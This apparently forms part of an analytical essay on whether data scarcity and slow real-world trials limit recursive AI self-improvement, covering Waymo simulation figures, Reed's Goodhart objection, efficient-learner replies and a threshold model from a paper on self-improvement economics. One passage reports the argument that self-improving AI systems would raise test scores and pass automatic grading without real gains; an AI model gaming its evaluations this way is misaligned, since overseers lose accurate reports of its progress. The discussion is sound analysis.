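In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Timothy B. Lee argues that building an accurate simulator requires a great deal of real data. Chess on a computer is the real game, but landing a simulated rocket is a different and probably easier problem than landing a real one. A real rocket can fail because someone orders the wrong part or because fuel sloshes around in a tank. If engineers understand such a fault well enough to simulate it, they can usually avoid it on the real rocket, and the simulator will leave out the faults they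 don't know about. Simulating an invasion is even harder, because a government can't hold practice invasions to collect data.

Lee's main example is the self-driving company Waymo, which said in 2021 that it had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. He takes this to show that even huge amounts of simulated driving have limits, because nobody can simulate the brain of a police officer directing traffic. But the same figures also suggest that a little real data can support a lot of simulation, since there were a thousand simulated miles for each real one. Lee's argument is stronger for rare deaths. Waymo's real miles were then about 7 per cent of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and simulated miles can't make up the difference unless simulated drivers cause accidents as real ones do.

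Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends the objection to work that involves no machinery. He thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the material for practice doesn't exist. The internet is full of code, which is the product of programming, but it has mostly descriptions and advice about negotiating or running a company. Learning from those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed rejects the hope that more efficient learners would solve the problem, because efficiency doesn't help a learner with no relevant data.

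Reed also argues that a company can't generate the missing data internally, because an AI system that doesn't yet understand a task can't judge whether its successor does it better. It would end up improving its test scores instead. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He says that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic grading accepts. This matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used that benchmark to measure its agents' progress. More speculatively, he argues that some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people make their choices.

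Lee and Reed agree with Hong that learning in the real world is slow, but they reject his unstated assumption that a good enough simulator exists or can be built in reasonable time. If they are right, then for many tasks neither simulation nor real-world practice is fast.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news report from July 2026, adds a historical argument from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They say the developers of self-driving cars followed a path similar to that of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. The process has taken decades for cars because safety concerns limit how quickly each round of driving can lead to the next. The example shows how irreversible mistakes can slow a whole industry, but it may be a poor guide to tasks where errors do little harm.

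The other side first replies that AI research happens mostly on computers. Code is easy to run and check, so AI systems could automate this research first and turn to the physical world later. They argue that the slowness of the real world therefore wouldn't hold back the work that matters most at the start. Reed told Transformer that AI research also involves running huge computing clusters, making chips and choosing promising experiments, all of which take real experience to learn. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he would expect months of recording before the data became useful, and he would expect the first attempt to use it to probably fail.

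A second reply is that the number of trials would not stay the same, because better learners would need fewer. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, expects AI researchers to find much more efficient learning methods quickly, because people show that such methods are possible. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. The robots that learned to walk in 20 minutes support this reply. The teenager is a less convincing example, since those 20 hours follow 16 years of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. An efficient learner could also answer part of Reed's objection by collecting the missing data itself after starting a job. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a learner without first testing it on a wide range of real problems.

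Another possible answer is to spend more money. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and Davidson expects the market to supply whatever they need. If he is right, companies can afford real experience, but getting it may still take a long time. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, points out that the supply of experts is limited. For some tasks he needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and more of them can't be trained quickly, even with a bigger budget. He warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

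Finally, a company that deploys many copies of a system can combine what they all learn, as already happens with robot fleets and Cursor's code editor. This contradicts the premise that trials can't run in parallel. Reed would probably not object, because he thinks progress requires widespread deployment. He denies only that a system could become superhuman at most things inside a data centre before anyone outside noticed. Some delays would remain however many copies there were. A drug that slows ageing, for example, might need 60 years of testing. Transformer reports that both sides mostly accept such delays.

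Computation can also be the slow part of a real-world trial. The survey by Luo and colleagues cites tests of the language model GPT-6 Astra on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, in which the robot spent about 90 per cent of each run waiting for computation. One attempt at handling an object took more than an hour. Faster computers would speed up such a system's real trials almost as much as its simulated ones, at least until movement took up most of the time.

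### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI systems already contribute enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. By this they mean that capabilities would grow faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power for training stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

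$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. The third is how much an increase in efficiency adds to capability.

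Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the first number is about 1. The third is about 6.5 if capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

Two Claude models that Anthropic released more than a year apart differ by 16 points on this index. Anthropic's engineers were gaining little or nothing from AI at the start of that period, and later estimated that it made them four times as productive. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But they expect each point to raise productivity by more as models improve, and they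 don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' estimate exceeds it. If AI had only doubled their productivity, each point would be worth about 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying what AI companies would have to measure.

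Both sides of the dispute could be partly right, because the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Models could rapidly get better at writing and testing algorithms while improving slowly at jobs that depend on scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in all kinds of work. A very capable research system might still invent a learning method that needs little data, and the faster progress would then spread to other work.

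Even the narrow loop could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose a system depends on two processes with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and AI can improve only the second. If their costs add up, the overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

If the two start out equal, making the second process infinitely efficient only doubles $A$. Likewise, if a robotics project spends half of each round on computation and half on real trials, an AI system that did all the computation instantly would make the project only twice as fast.

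More robots would finish the trials sooner, but they cost money, which more capable robots could earn. Cunningham and colleagues also include this loop in their model, with revenue paying for the data that improves the next system, but they expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the one inside AI research.
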